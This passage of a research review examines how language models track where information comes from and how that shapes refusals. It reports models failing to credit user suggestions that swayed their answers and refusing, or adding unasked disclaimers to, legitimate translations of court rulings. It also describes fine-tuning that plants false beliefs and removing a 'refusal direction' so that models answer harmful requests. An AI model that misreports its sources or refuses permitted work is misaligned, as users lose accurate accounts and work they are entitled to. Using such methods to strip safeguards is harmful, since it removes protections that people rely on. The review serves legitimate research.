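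In the two smaller models, the researchers also steered the values stored for the question and answer. They steered along the average difference between the values after a document that supports the answer and the values after an irrelevant one. They computed this direction from some kinds of fact and tested it on others. Steering by three times the average difference reversed 98.9 to 100% of the replies about the source, while steering by the same amount in random directions reversed at most 1.1%. In the cases they checked, the model could still repeat its answer and quote the document, so steering hadn't simply scrambled its memory of the conversation.

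Steering during the answer also changed which source the models used. When the prompt told them to trust a document that gave Tokyo as the capital of France, steering toward memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered fact. When the prompt warned that the document might be wrong, steering toward the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's claim. Random directions switched at most 4% of answers in the same tests, except in the test of steering OLMo toward the document, where they switched 24%.

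The model uses a trace of where its answer came from, but it's less clear what the trace records. The direction comes from comparing documents that contain the answer with documents that don't, so it could mean "the document had the answer" whether or not the model relied on it. To get closer to measuring the model's actual use of the document, Afendulev and colleagues kept a false document fixed and changed only the instruction, so that the model followed the document in one run and ignored it in the other. The resulting direction could stop Qwen from naming the document as its source, but almost never made it start. The two runs also ended in different answers, so the direction may partly encode the answer itself.

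### When a user's suggestion changes the answer

Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs where the model's unedited reply named the expected source, so their results don't show how accurate such replies usually are. Their accuracy is poor when the source is a user's suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats, and as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it or gave the same answer in at least three repeats.

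The score is the average of a model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so a model that always says "none" gets 0.5. Eleven models from leading companies scored 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them credited the user in only 1 to 31% of the influential cases. GPT-5 mini credited the user in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained open models on the models' own replies, using a method they call CREDIT. They changed only the last line of each reply, so that it named the suggestion if and only if the suggestion had influenced the reply.

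| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers matching the suggestion, before | Answers matching the suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the better test because a rule of attributing the answer to the user whenever it matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89 on all answers, but no better than 0.5 among answers that match. The trained models learned more than that rule.

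The training didn't always carry over. After training with several kinds of outside information, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers in a question's metadata, which it hadn't trained on, but stayed near 0.63 on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. Teaching the model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning didn't help users, who see only the final answer. It scored 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer.

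A CREDIT model might use a trace like the one Afendulev and colleagues found, or it might have learned which questions it can answer without help. Zhou and colleagues report that CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer, but they don't claim the models introspect. A more direct test would be to copy the cached question and answer between two runs of a CREDIT model, one with an influential suggestion and one without.

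### A gold medal for Ed Sheeran

As a model answers, it can look back at the cache entries for a document in its prompt, but a document from training leaves only small changes to the weights. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found early evidence that those changes may not retain a warning attached to the document. A disclaimer at the top of every training document made models less likely to accept very implausible falsehoods, but had little or no effect on plausible ones.

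In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger warnings. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the start and end of each one saying that its content was false. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

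| What the model had seen | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| Documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The result was similar when warnings came before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. When the text was in the prompt, the model usually connected the warnings with the claim and rejected the claim, but when it was trained on the same text, it learned the claim and mostly lost the warnings. So even if a probe finds a clear attribution signal while a model reads a document, the attribution may be lost when the model is trained on that document.

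Other labels failed too. Mayne and colleagues marked the claims as fiction, attributed them to unreliable sources or gave them a 3% chance of being true. A smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every version. The fiction and unreliable-source labels are the closest to ordinary attribution, since they identify the claim's source or the kind of text it belongs to.

Two changes to the documents did help. Adding the true version of events, such as naming the real winner, Noah Lyles, lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked far better, with belief rates of 0% and 7% on the two claims tested. The 7% was for documents stating that an invented man was not a dentist. The model denied that he was a dentist when asked openly, but still tended to fill in "dentist" when completing a sentence about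 him.

These experiments use thousands of documents about one claim in a short period of training. Ordinary training is more varied, and models generally identify Hogwarts as fictional, perhaps because so much text discusses Harry Potter as a series of books. The result shows that even a very explicit label can be lost in training, but not that this always happens.

### Why the warning gets lost

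A network could in principle store the documents, warnings included, without treating the claim as true. Mayne and colleagues tested whether training could produce this result by fine-tuning a model on documents about an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, with warnings around every mention. They mixed in answers to 150 questions about the claim, none of which accepted it. The model learned to predict the documents as well as when it was trained without the answers, and it continued to reject the claim. But when the researchers removed the answers and kept training on the documents, the belief rate rose quickly.

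They conclude that training has an *inductive bias* toward representing the claim as true, meaning that it favours this solution over others that fit the documents equally well. This describes the failure more than it explains it, and they leave the origin of the bias open. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, suggests that the bias may arise because the warning has few tokens compared with the rest of the document. That is a guess, and the repeated warnings count against it because they made up a large part of the text.

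The success of "did not win" suggests that a model may instead accept a claim because doing so helps it predict the document. A model that accepts Sheeran's victory can still predict nearly every sentence of a document that has warnings around it, but it will do badly on a sentence that denies the victory. In a short follow-up experiment, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim before each document and didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. The model didn't come to accept the claim at all. Perhaps the paragraph already supplied what the model needed to predict the document, so storing the claim in the weights would have helped little.

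### The same falsehood in the prompt and in the weights

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compared putting a false fact in Qwen3-8B's prompt with fine-tuning the model on documents about that fact. When the fact was in a labelled part of the prompt, the original model sometimes went along with it, but almost always named the prompt as its source. The fine-tuned copy presented the fact as its own knowledge.

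They also examined the activations with a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to output. When the original model processed text based on the false fact, the lens showed words like "false" and "wrong" far more often than usual. In the fine-tuned model, these words were about as rare as when it recalled true facts. The fine-tuned model still reacted to other false facts in the prompt, so it hadn't stopped detecting falsehoods in general. However, counting such words measures doubt, and fine-tuning could remove a model's doubt about a claim while leaving some record of where the claim came from.

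A third version of the model complicates the contrast between reading and training. Sutradhar and Roger trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, each of which also appeared in the labelled part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the same part of the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The lens also no longer showed signs of doubt about the new facts. A model that normally names its source while reading can therefore learn to stop doing so, even when the source is still in the prompt.

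Even this model named the prompt as the source more often for facts about events after its original training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model has no other knowledge of these events, so the prompt would be the obvious source.

### Training a model to remember its sources

Training can shape a model's weights so that it treats sources differently, if telling them apart is useful during training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one marking statements that agreed with the rest of the training data and the other marking statements that contradicted it. When the model later trained on new statements,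 it relied more on those with the string that had marked consistent statements. The effect was small but consistent. In *Negation Neglect*, the model had no earlier training from which to learn that the warnings were useful. Relying more on a reliable source is also different from remembering which source made a claim.

A model seems to need practice connecting claims to their sources before it can name where a claim came from. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models to name the document behind an answer without searching for it. Adding the title at the end of each document worked poorly, because the models could link the title to the original wording but rarely to a paraphrase. The researchers then generated questions that gave a title and asked for the document's facts, along with answers that ended by citing the right titles. This raised the share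 of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over adding titles alone.

Penman changed the training process instead of the text. During training, a *gradient* specifies how to adjust each weight so that the model predicts a document better. Penman trained a small add-on network, called Goggles, to edit these gradients. Goggles learned by comparing the model after training with a copy prompted to treat the documents as fiction. Penman then used Goggles while training Qwen3-8B on new documents without warnings. The model identified their claims as fictional about 91% of the time, compared with about 9% after ordinary training on documents with explicit warnings.

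Another version of Goggles taught the model that the documents were test material planted by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model named this source in nearly all its answers about whether the content was real, and never when asked about unrelated matters. This shows that weights can store a claim together with its source. But each version of Goggles gives the same label to every document it processes, and a new label takes about 190 hours of computing on high-end chips, so distinguishing the sources in a large body of training data this way would take a lot of computing.

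## Harmful text that is mentioned and not used: moderation and harmless tasks

Attribution can matter for what a model should refuse, as well as for what it should believe. A court clerk who asks a model to translate a description of an assault isn't endorsing the assault, so the model would be wrong to refuse because the words are violent. Studies of this problem mostly measure behaviour, so they show what a refusal mechanism would have to get right, but not what it responds to inside the model.

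### Flagging the people who object

*Counterspeech* is a reply that challenges hateful or false content, and it often repeats the words it objects to. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply for *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. In one pair, a post uses the phrase "an experimental gene therapy" to describe a COVID vaccine, and the reply only mentions the phrase to say that the claim is inaccurate.

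The models received one text at a time and had two separate tasks. In the first, they classified the text as using harmful language or mentioning it. In the second, they determined whether it was hate speech or misinformation, which is the judgment a moderation system would act on. The table gives error rates for two models that are several generations old.

| Error | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
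| Reply to hate speech labelled as use | 6.8% | 20.0% |
| Hate speech labelled as mention | 20.0% | 4.4% |
| Reply flagged as hate speech | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Reply to misinformation labelled as use | 8.1% | 23.4% |
| Misinformation labelled as mention | 49.8% | 3.9% |
| Reply flagged as misinformation | 22.1% | 10.2% |

Gligorić and colleagues argue that models wrongly flag harmless replies because they mistake mention for use. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies it had wrongly labelled as use, but only 4.5% of those it had labelled correctly. That fits their argument, though a subtle or badly worded reply could also cause both errors. The comparison between models is evidence against the argument, because GPT-4 mistook more replies for use than GPT-3.5 did but flagged fewer of them. A model can apparently tell that a reply is harmless even when it fails to classify it as a mention.

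Some of the errors seem to come from individual words. Replies about vaccination were more likely to be flagged if they contained terms like "mRNA", and less likely if they rejected the claim in strong terms such as "fake" or "lies". GPT-4 flagged 12% of replies to hatred of Jews but under 1% of replies to hatred of migrants.

Quotation marks didn't help either. GPT-4 flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is more severe. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 of these replies contained quotation marks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, there is no sign here that GPT-4 treated the marks as evidence that the words were someone else's.

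The researchers then changed GPT-4's prompt to define use and mention, state that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, give examples and ask the model to reason step by step. The share of replies flagged as hate speech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, and the share flagged as misinformation fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. Detection of real hate speech fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%, as did detection of real misinformation, from 92.0% to 89.6%.

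This is better evidence that the distinction matters, because errors fell when the researchers changed the prompt. But the prompt also told GPT-4 how to treat mentions. The model may already have been able to recognise them but lacked the information that the moderation rules made an exception for them.

### A perfect score with an explanation

Tests of newer models on this distinction are scarce. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built one for misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of English and Hindi written in Roman letters. The test has 416 sentences, including 72 pairs in which both sentences contain the same slur, but one is labelled misogynistic and the other condemns the word. A system gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both sentences correctly, so it can't succeed by reacting to the slur alone.

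An unnamed frontier model classified all 416 sentences correctly. Yadav and Bhardwaj call this an optimistic ceiling, because the model had already been exposed to the test's design and the sentences follow a few dozen simple templates. The best of their simple word-based classifiers got both sentences right in 82% of the slur pairs with the slur hidden, so many of the answers can be inferred from words like *galat* ("wrong").

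The labels raise a more basic problem. The main example of a misogynistic sentence translates as "She was called [slur]", and its partner as "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong". The first sentence reports what somebody said, so both sentences mention the slur in the broad sense. The frontier model marked two such templates as borderline because they reported the slur without condemning it. The test therefore partly measures whether a speaker condemns an insult rather than whether she is making it. Faller's rule that people become weakly committed to reports they don't dispute gives some reason to consider condemnation, but a victim describing what happened to her may not add that it was wrong.

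### Refusing to translate a court ruling

A moderation system judges a text, but a chatbot asked to work on the text can also refuse. *Over-refusal* means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles or contains something harmful. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses a strict version of this idea, in which refusing a benign task is always an error, however harmful the text is. One of its examples asks a model to translate "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French.

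Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, was tested on several harmless tasks involving harmful text. It refused 37% of requests to translate the text, 28% of requests to classify its sentiment and 24% of requests to list keywords, but under 2% of requests to label every word with its part of speech. The refusals don't seem to depend on how much harmful material the answer would contain, since part-of-speech labelling reprints the whole text and a sentiment label is a single word. However, the translation and sentiment figures rest on fewer than 50 requests each, and the texts may have differed between tasks.

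Newer models have largely solved XSTest, an older set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, according to Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. They designed a harder test around work at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use language models to draft translations and summaries. They chose the 100 most severe passages, mostly about sexual offences, from the court's public criminal rulings. They didn't consider whether models refused the passages, so that the test wouldn't favour any particular model. They combined the passages with two tasks and four languages to make 5,200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

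| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Added a disclaimer to a summary | Added a disclaimer to a translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

All five are open models of moderate size, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently. The five now rarely refuse outright, but they still commonly add disclaimers, such as a warning that the passage describes "a horrific act". In a translation, this puts the model's opinion next to the court's words, and a reader has to work out which is which. Translating a text, like interpreting a speech, does not imply agreement with it, so the model has no need to distance itself from the passage.

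The refusals also depended on factors unrelated to attribution. Llama refused to translate 13.6% of the passages into French and 1.9% of the same passages into German. Both models that often refused did so more when the instruction was in the passage's language than when it was in the target language. About a quarter of the variation was chance, since the same model responded differently to the same prompt on different attempts.

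A model can refuse because of text that the user never wrote. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Maskey, Dras and Naseem gave models harmless questions and passages to use in answering them, some of which were harmful. For example, a question about how doctors evaluate chest pain came with two ordinary medical passages and one about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the questions, and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since the prompt told the model to use only the passages, and in some cases all of them were harmful.

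These errors can also weaken moderation. Some systems translate a comment into English before checking it for abuse, and *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-trained models sometimes decline to translate toxic comments. The most abusive comments might then go unchecked.

### The same compliance counted as a failure

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, arguing that a model should stop a harmless task when it finds harmful material in the text. They compare the model to a human translator and cite a professional code, which they read as requiring translators to refuse material that could harm the public, such as text about producing weapons.

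To test this, they had an uncensored model write answers to harmful questions and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. The answers average about 311 tokens and cover ten categories, including hate, sexual content, graphic violence and self-harm. Nine models then performed nine tasks on each answer. Some tasks mostly reproduce the text, such as translating, polishing or summarising it. Others add to it, such as extending or explaining it, and some use only its topic or style to write new posts.

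The moderation classifier also judged the outputs. On average, translating an entry produced harmful output 51% of the time, compared with 40% for summarizing it and 7% for writing a new post on the same topic. The number of tasks that produced harmful output varied widely by model. Qwen3 averaged 3.9 of the nine tasks per entry, and Llama 3 averaged 0.2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models from late 2025, averaged 3.2 and 3.5.

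The model families rank differently depending on the test. Qwen3 never refused a Swiss court passage, which made it the best model in that test, but it was one of the worst in this one. Llama models refused many legitimate requests in the studies of over-refusal, but Llama 3 had the best score here. The exact versions differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. But a tendency to do whatever the task requires would produce the same reversal.

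The scoring contributes to this, because the same classifier will usually label a faithful translation of a harmful text as harmful too. The translation score therefore largely measures whether the model translated the text. A summary can avoid the label by reporting what the text says from the model's point of view, which a translator isn't free to do. In one example, a model described a text as demeaning people of colour, listed the slurs in it and said that people should avoid them. Neither the human annotators nor the classifier labelled this summary as harmful.

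In a smaller experiment, Chu and colleagues asked six of the models to check whether 94 hateful entries were safe before translating them. Harmful output fell below 5% in five models and from 100% to 28% in the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' decisions to translate or refuse matched their own safety judgments more than 93% of the time. They could evidently recognise the material as harmful, and often didn't act on this unless asked to check. But an instruction to check for safety also implies that the model should refuse unsafe text, so the models would probably have refused a moderator who needed the same translation.

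Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal can't occur on their data because the entries are too severe to appear even in an educational or explanatory context. They accept that it could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of what a discriminatory term means. But severe material can also have legitimate uses. Criminal courts, for example, have to describe graphic violence and translate accounts of it, and this was the category that most often led to harmful output in the study.

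### What quotation removes and what it leaves

The two groups of researchers partly disagree because they have different texts in mind. The chlorine gas example is a question, so translating it doesn't tell anyone how to make the gas, whereas Chu and colleagues' entries are answers, so a translation may contain something a reader can use. Their illustration is a document with instructions for building a nuclear bomb, but they didn't measure how models handle weapon instructions specifically, since the only category defined as instructions concerns self-harm.

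The disagreement also comes from treating several kinds of harm as one. A text can do harm through *endorsement*, when it wins support for a false or hateful claim; through *offence*, when the words themselves hurt readers; or through *information*, such as how to make a weapon or where a stranger lives. Quotation removes the speaker's commitment, which is central to endorsement, but it leaves the information intact, because a recipe works equally well whether the person who passes it on recommends or condemns it.

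| Harm | Text the user supplies | Task | Should it matter that the words are someone else's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A post claiming that a vaccine alters DNA | Write a reply that quotes the claim and rejects it | Yes, because the reply takes the opposite position |
| Endorsement | The same post | Make it more persuasive | No, because the result is ready for someone to assert |
| Offence | A comment containing a slur | Decide whether it breaks a site's rules | Yes, and the answer needn't repeat the slur |
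| Offence | A threat quoted in a court ruling | Translate it | Mostly, although the words may still upset a reader |
| Information | Working instructions for a weapon | Translate them | No, because the instructions still work |
| Information | The same instructions | Decide whether they break a site's rules | No, but the answer is harmless anyway |

Neither rule gives the right result for every row. "Always perform a benign task" wrongly allows a translation of the weapon instructions, and "stop when the text is harmful" wrongly blocks the reply, the court ruling and both moderation decisions. A good refusal mechanism would have to take into account both who endorses the words and what the answer would pass on to its readers.

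Even on questions of endorsement and offence, attribution isn't a complete defence. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that someone can hide their real intention behind a mention, and that people disagree about whether mentioning certain slurs is acceptable when a milder wording is available. A model that treated all quoted text more leniently would be easy to evade, since anyone can put quotation marks around their own insult.

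For information, the main counterargument is that someone who pastes in a set of instructions already has them, so a translation may add little. This argument does not depend on attribution. OpenAI's published rules for its models seem to leave room for it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives detailed bomb instructions as an example of something a model should never provide. But according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, that version of the rules allows a model to transform hazardous information or sensitive personal data that the user supplies. The exception is sexual content involving minors, which the model may not transform.

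Chu and colleagues answer that a translation can reach people who couldn't read the original. Their example is a text on ways to bully people, which French-speaking communities can use once a model has translated it. How much this matters depends on the text and the task. Translating a dangerous document brings it to new readers, and extending it may add steps the user didn't have, but classifying it does neither.

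These refusal studies change the text or the task, and none varies attribution alone, so they can't show whether a model refuses less when the words are attributed to someone other than the user. A better experiment would ask a model to translate two texts, an insult and a set of harmful instructions that work. In one version the user wrote the text and wants to send it to someone, and in the other the user received it and wants to report it. A model that reacts only to harmful words would treat the two versions alike. A model that relies too heavily on attribution would translate both texts for the user who received them. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of harm would be more willing to translate the insult when the user received it, but no more willing to translate the instructions.

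## What the refusal decision reads, and whether it could read attribution

A model's decision to refuse can depend on who is making a threat only if that information reaches the computation that makes the decision. Researchers say refusal *reads* a signal if changing the signal in the activations changes the decision. They have tested several candidates, including harm, moral content, the requested task and the model's persona. Nobody seems to have tested attribution directly, but the work on the other candidates suggests where it could affect the decision and how to look for it.

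### Separating harm from refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones, at the tokens that the chat template puts between the user's message and the reply. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the vector's direction from the activations, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

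In the yoga reply, the vector may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model start a refusal and then add the usual justification. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, separated harm from refusal by collecting harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template's closing tokens.

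| Request | Activation at the end of the instruction resembles | Activation at the end of the prompt resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt. The harmfulness and refusal directions are also nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is about 0.1 in Llama 2, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

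Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which means that the request is harmless. The refusal direction seems to favour words of refusal even where they mean something else. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may indeed work at the shallow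 level of word choice.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven refusal directions and found that they produce different kinds of refusal. With some, for example, the model objects on ethical grounds, and with others it treats the request as unclear.

Given Zhao and colleagues' result, attribution could affect refusal in two ways. Attributing a threat to a court ruling could lower the model's harm rating for the text. It could also leave that rating unchanged and weaken only the link between harm and refusal. The model would then be more like a court translator, who can recognize a threat as harmful and still translate it.

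### What OLMo's refusals depend on

Models can judge whether an action is right or wrong, and a refusal could depend on that information as well as on harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests whether it does. The work starts from directions that separate moral from neutral text, such as a sentence about a woman returning extra change and one about a woman counting her change. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of similar requests, with one acceptable and one unacceptable request in each pair. In one illustrative pair, the first request is for help embezzling an employer's funds and the second is for help managing them honestly.

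Copying activations from one request of a pair into the other changes the model's scores for refusing and for disapproving. Reblitz-Richardson restricted the copying to the k most important moral directions and computed

R(k) = (change from copying k directions) / (change from copying everything)

| What was copied | R for moral judgment | R for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.05 | 0.03 |
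| 3 moral directions | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| The harm direction alone | – | 0.33 |

Copying more moral content keeps increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal levels off near the level reached with the harm direction alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm but not on most of the moral content that affects its judgments.

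The levelling-off appeared in both batches of pairs, but the gap between judgment and refusal is less certain. The 95% interval for a closely related measure of the gap is −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment also measured scores along directions, not replies. OLMo rarely refuses because of intent, and in a separate test it declined only about 17% of the requests with the worst intentions.

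The last row of the table matters most for attribution. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, the other two thirds come from something other than the harm or moral directions. So "refusal reads harm" is too strong a summary if it means that refusal depends on nothing else. The remainder could include the wording of the request or the kind of help the user wants. No evidence points to attribution in particular, since the requests in the published examples are all the user's own.

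Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while copying harm alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B gave an intermediate result, but from too few pairs to be conclusive. The evidence for gpt-oss-20b is only correlational, with the refusal direction resembling the harm direction more than it resembles other moral content. Only OLMo was tested with the full series of copying experiments, so the comparison between families is tentative. If it holds, Llama would be the better place to look for attribution, because moral judgments often depend on who said or did something.

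### How training decides what refusal reads

Reblitz-Richardson also used OLMo's public checkpoints to examine where refusal comes from. The moral directions form early and mostly survive chat training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 between the versions before and after it. The refusal direction has a similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model. Chat training therefore builds most of the refusal mechanism, and what the mechanism reads probably depends on the examples used in that training.

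Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied a problem with those examples. A harmful training request also contains a lot of harmless language, and a model that learns to refuse the whole request can also associate refusal with the harmless parts, which the researchers call *refusal triggers*. For example, one training request is about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and its trigger is about how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely".

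They trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests and measured how often it refused the triggers.

| Training | Triggers refused | Heavily reworded triggers refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 100% | 96.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones | 71.4% | 45.4% |

In a similar experiment with Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than the harmless requests it answered did. Xue and colleagues then replaced the ordinary harmless examples with ones built from the triggers, paired with helpful answers. The Llama 3 model's refusal rate on school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%. However, it also answered somewhat more of the harmful requests, with the rate on one test rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

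Quotation could become a trigger in the same way. If a model's training includes many refusals of requests that contain quoted abuse, and few examples of helping moderators or courts with such text, the model could learn to refuse whenever abuse appears in quotation marks. Training could instead include pairs of requests that contain the same insult, with a refusal when the user wants to send it and help when the user wants to report it. This might teach the model to use information about whether the insult is the user's own or someone else's.

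A model's persona can affect refusal at a late stage. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward a compliant persona, which sharply reduced refusals. Removing the persona component in a late layer brought Llama's refusals back almost to their normal rate, while removing a random component had no effect. The persona and refusal directions had cosine similarities of only −0.18 and −0.28, so they weren't simply cancelling out. Zhong and Li conclude that the steered model still computes a refusal signal but doesn't act on it. Steering also made more than half of Llama's replies incoherent, but removing the persona component made incoherent replies rare.

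The persona result shows that refusal can depend on information other than the request's content, and that this information can affect refusal after the model has assessed the harm. It isn't evidence that refusal depends on attribution, because a persona is the character who answers, while attribution concerns whose words the prompt contains.

### Mistaken refusals stay close to their task

The refusal decision may also depend on the task. Maskey and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B often refuses to translate a harmful text but almost never refuses to label its parts of speech. To see how the task affects the model internally, they compared its activations across five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, question answering from supplied passages, deciphering and rephrasing.

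They measured how well the activations separate into groups with the *silhouette score*,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is an activation's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. For the five tasks, the average score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12. For refused and answered requests within the same task, it peaked later and reached only 0.17. A translation request that the model wrongly refuses therefore looks much like any other translation request, and not much like a request for help with a crime.

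Maskey and colleagues also computed a direction for over-refusal, which runs from harmless tasks the model answered to harmless tasks it refused. At layer 17, its cosine similarity to the ordinary refusal direction was 0.41, so the two overlap only partly. Steering against the ordinary direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. A correction tailored to each task eliminated the mistaken refusals in their test, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 30%.

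This analysis covers only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis. In a larger set with twelve tasks, the similarity between the two directions was 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B. Over-refusals lay inside their task groups in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B, but the evidence that they have their own geometry comes mainly from Llama.

Maskey and colleagues found that a probe could tell mistaken refusals from correct ones almost perfectly from the first layer, before the model has done much processing. They warn that the probe may have picked up on differences in wording, because the harmful instructions and the harmless tasks came from different datasets. The task groups at layer 12 may similarly reflect each task's template rather than the task itself. Every request for a given task used the same template, such as "Translate the following sentence", and a probe could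 identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer. Expressing each task in many different ways would test this.

### Three accounts of the decision

These findings suggest three accounts of what refusal reads, and they make different predictions when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Refusal reads | Same text, different task | Same text and task, different person behind the words |
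|---|---|---|
| Harmful content alone | No change | No change |
| Content combined with the task | Refusals change | No change |
| Content weighted by attribution | No change | Refusals change |

A single word can have a large effect on whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) inserted an unrelated word with harmful associations into prompts that Qwen3.5-4B often answered. They counted only cases where the same model, in a separate chat, could pick out the word that didn't belong. Refusals still rose by 31 percentage points when the word came at the start, 19 in the middle and 33 at the end. In harmless prompts that eight models tended to refuse, replacing one word with a synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points.

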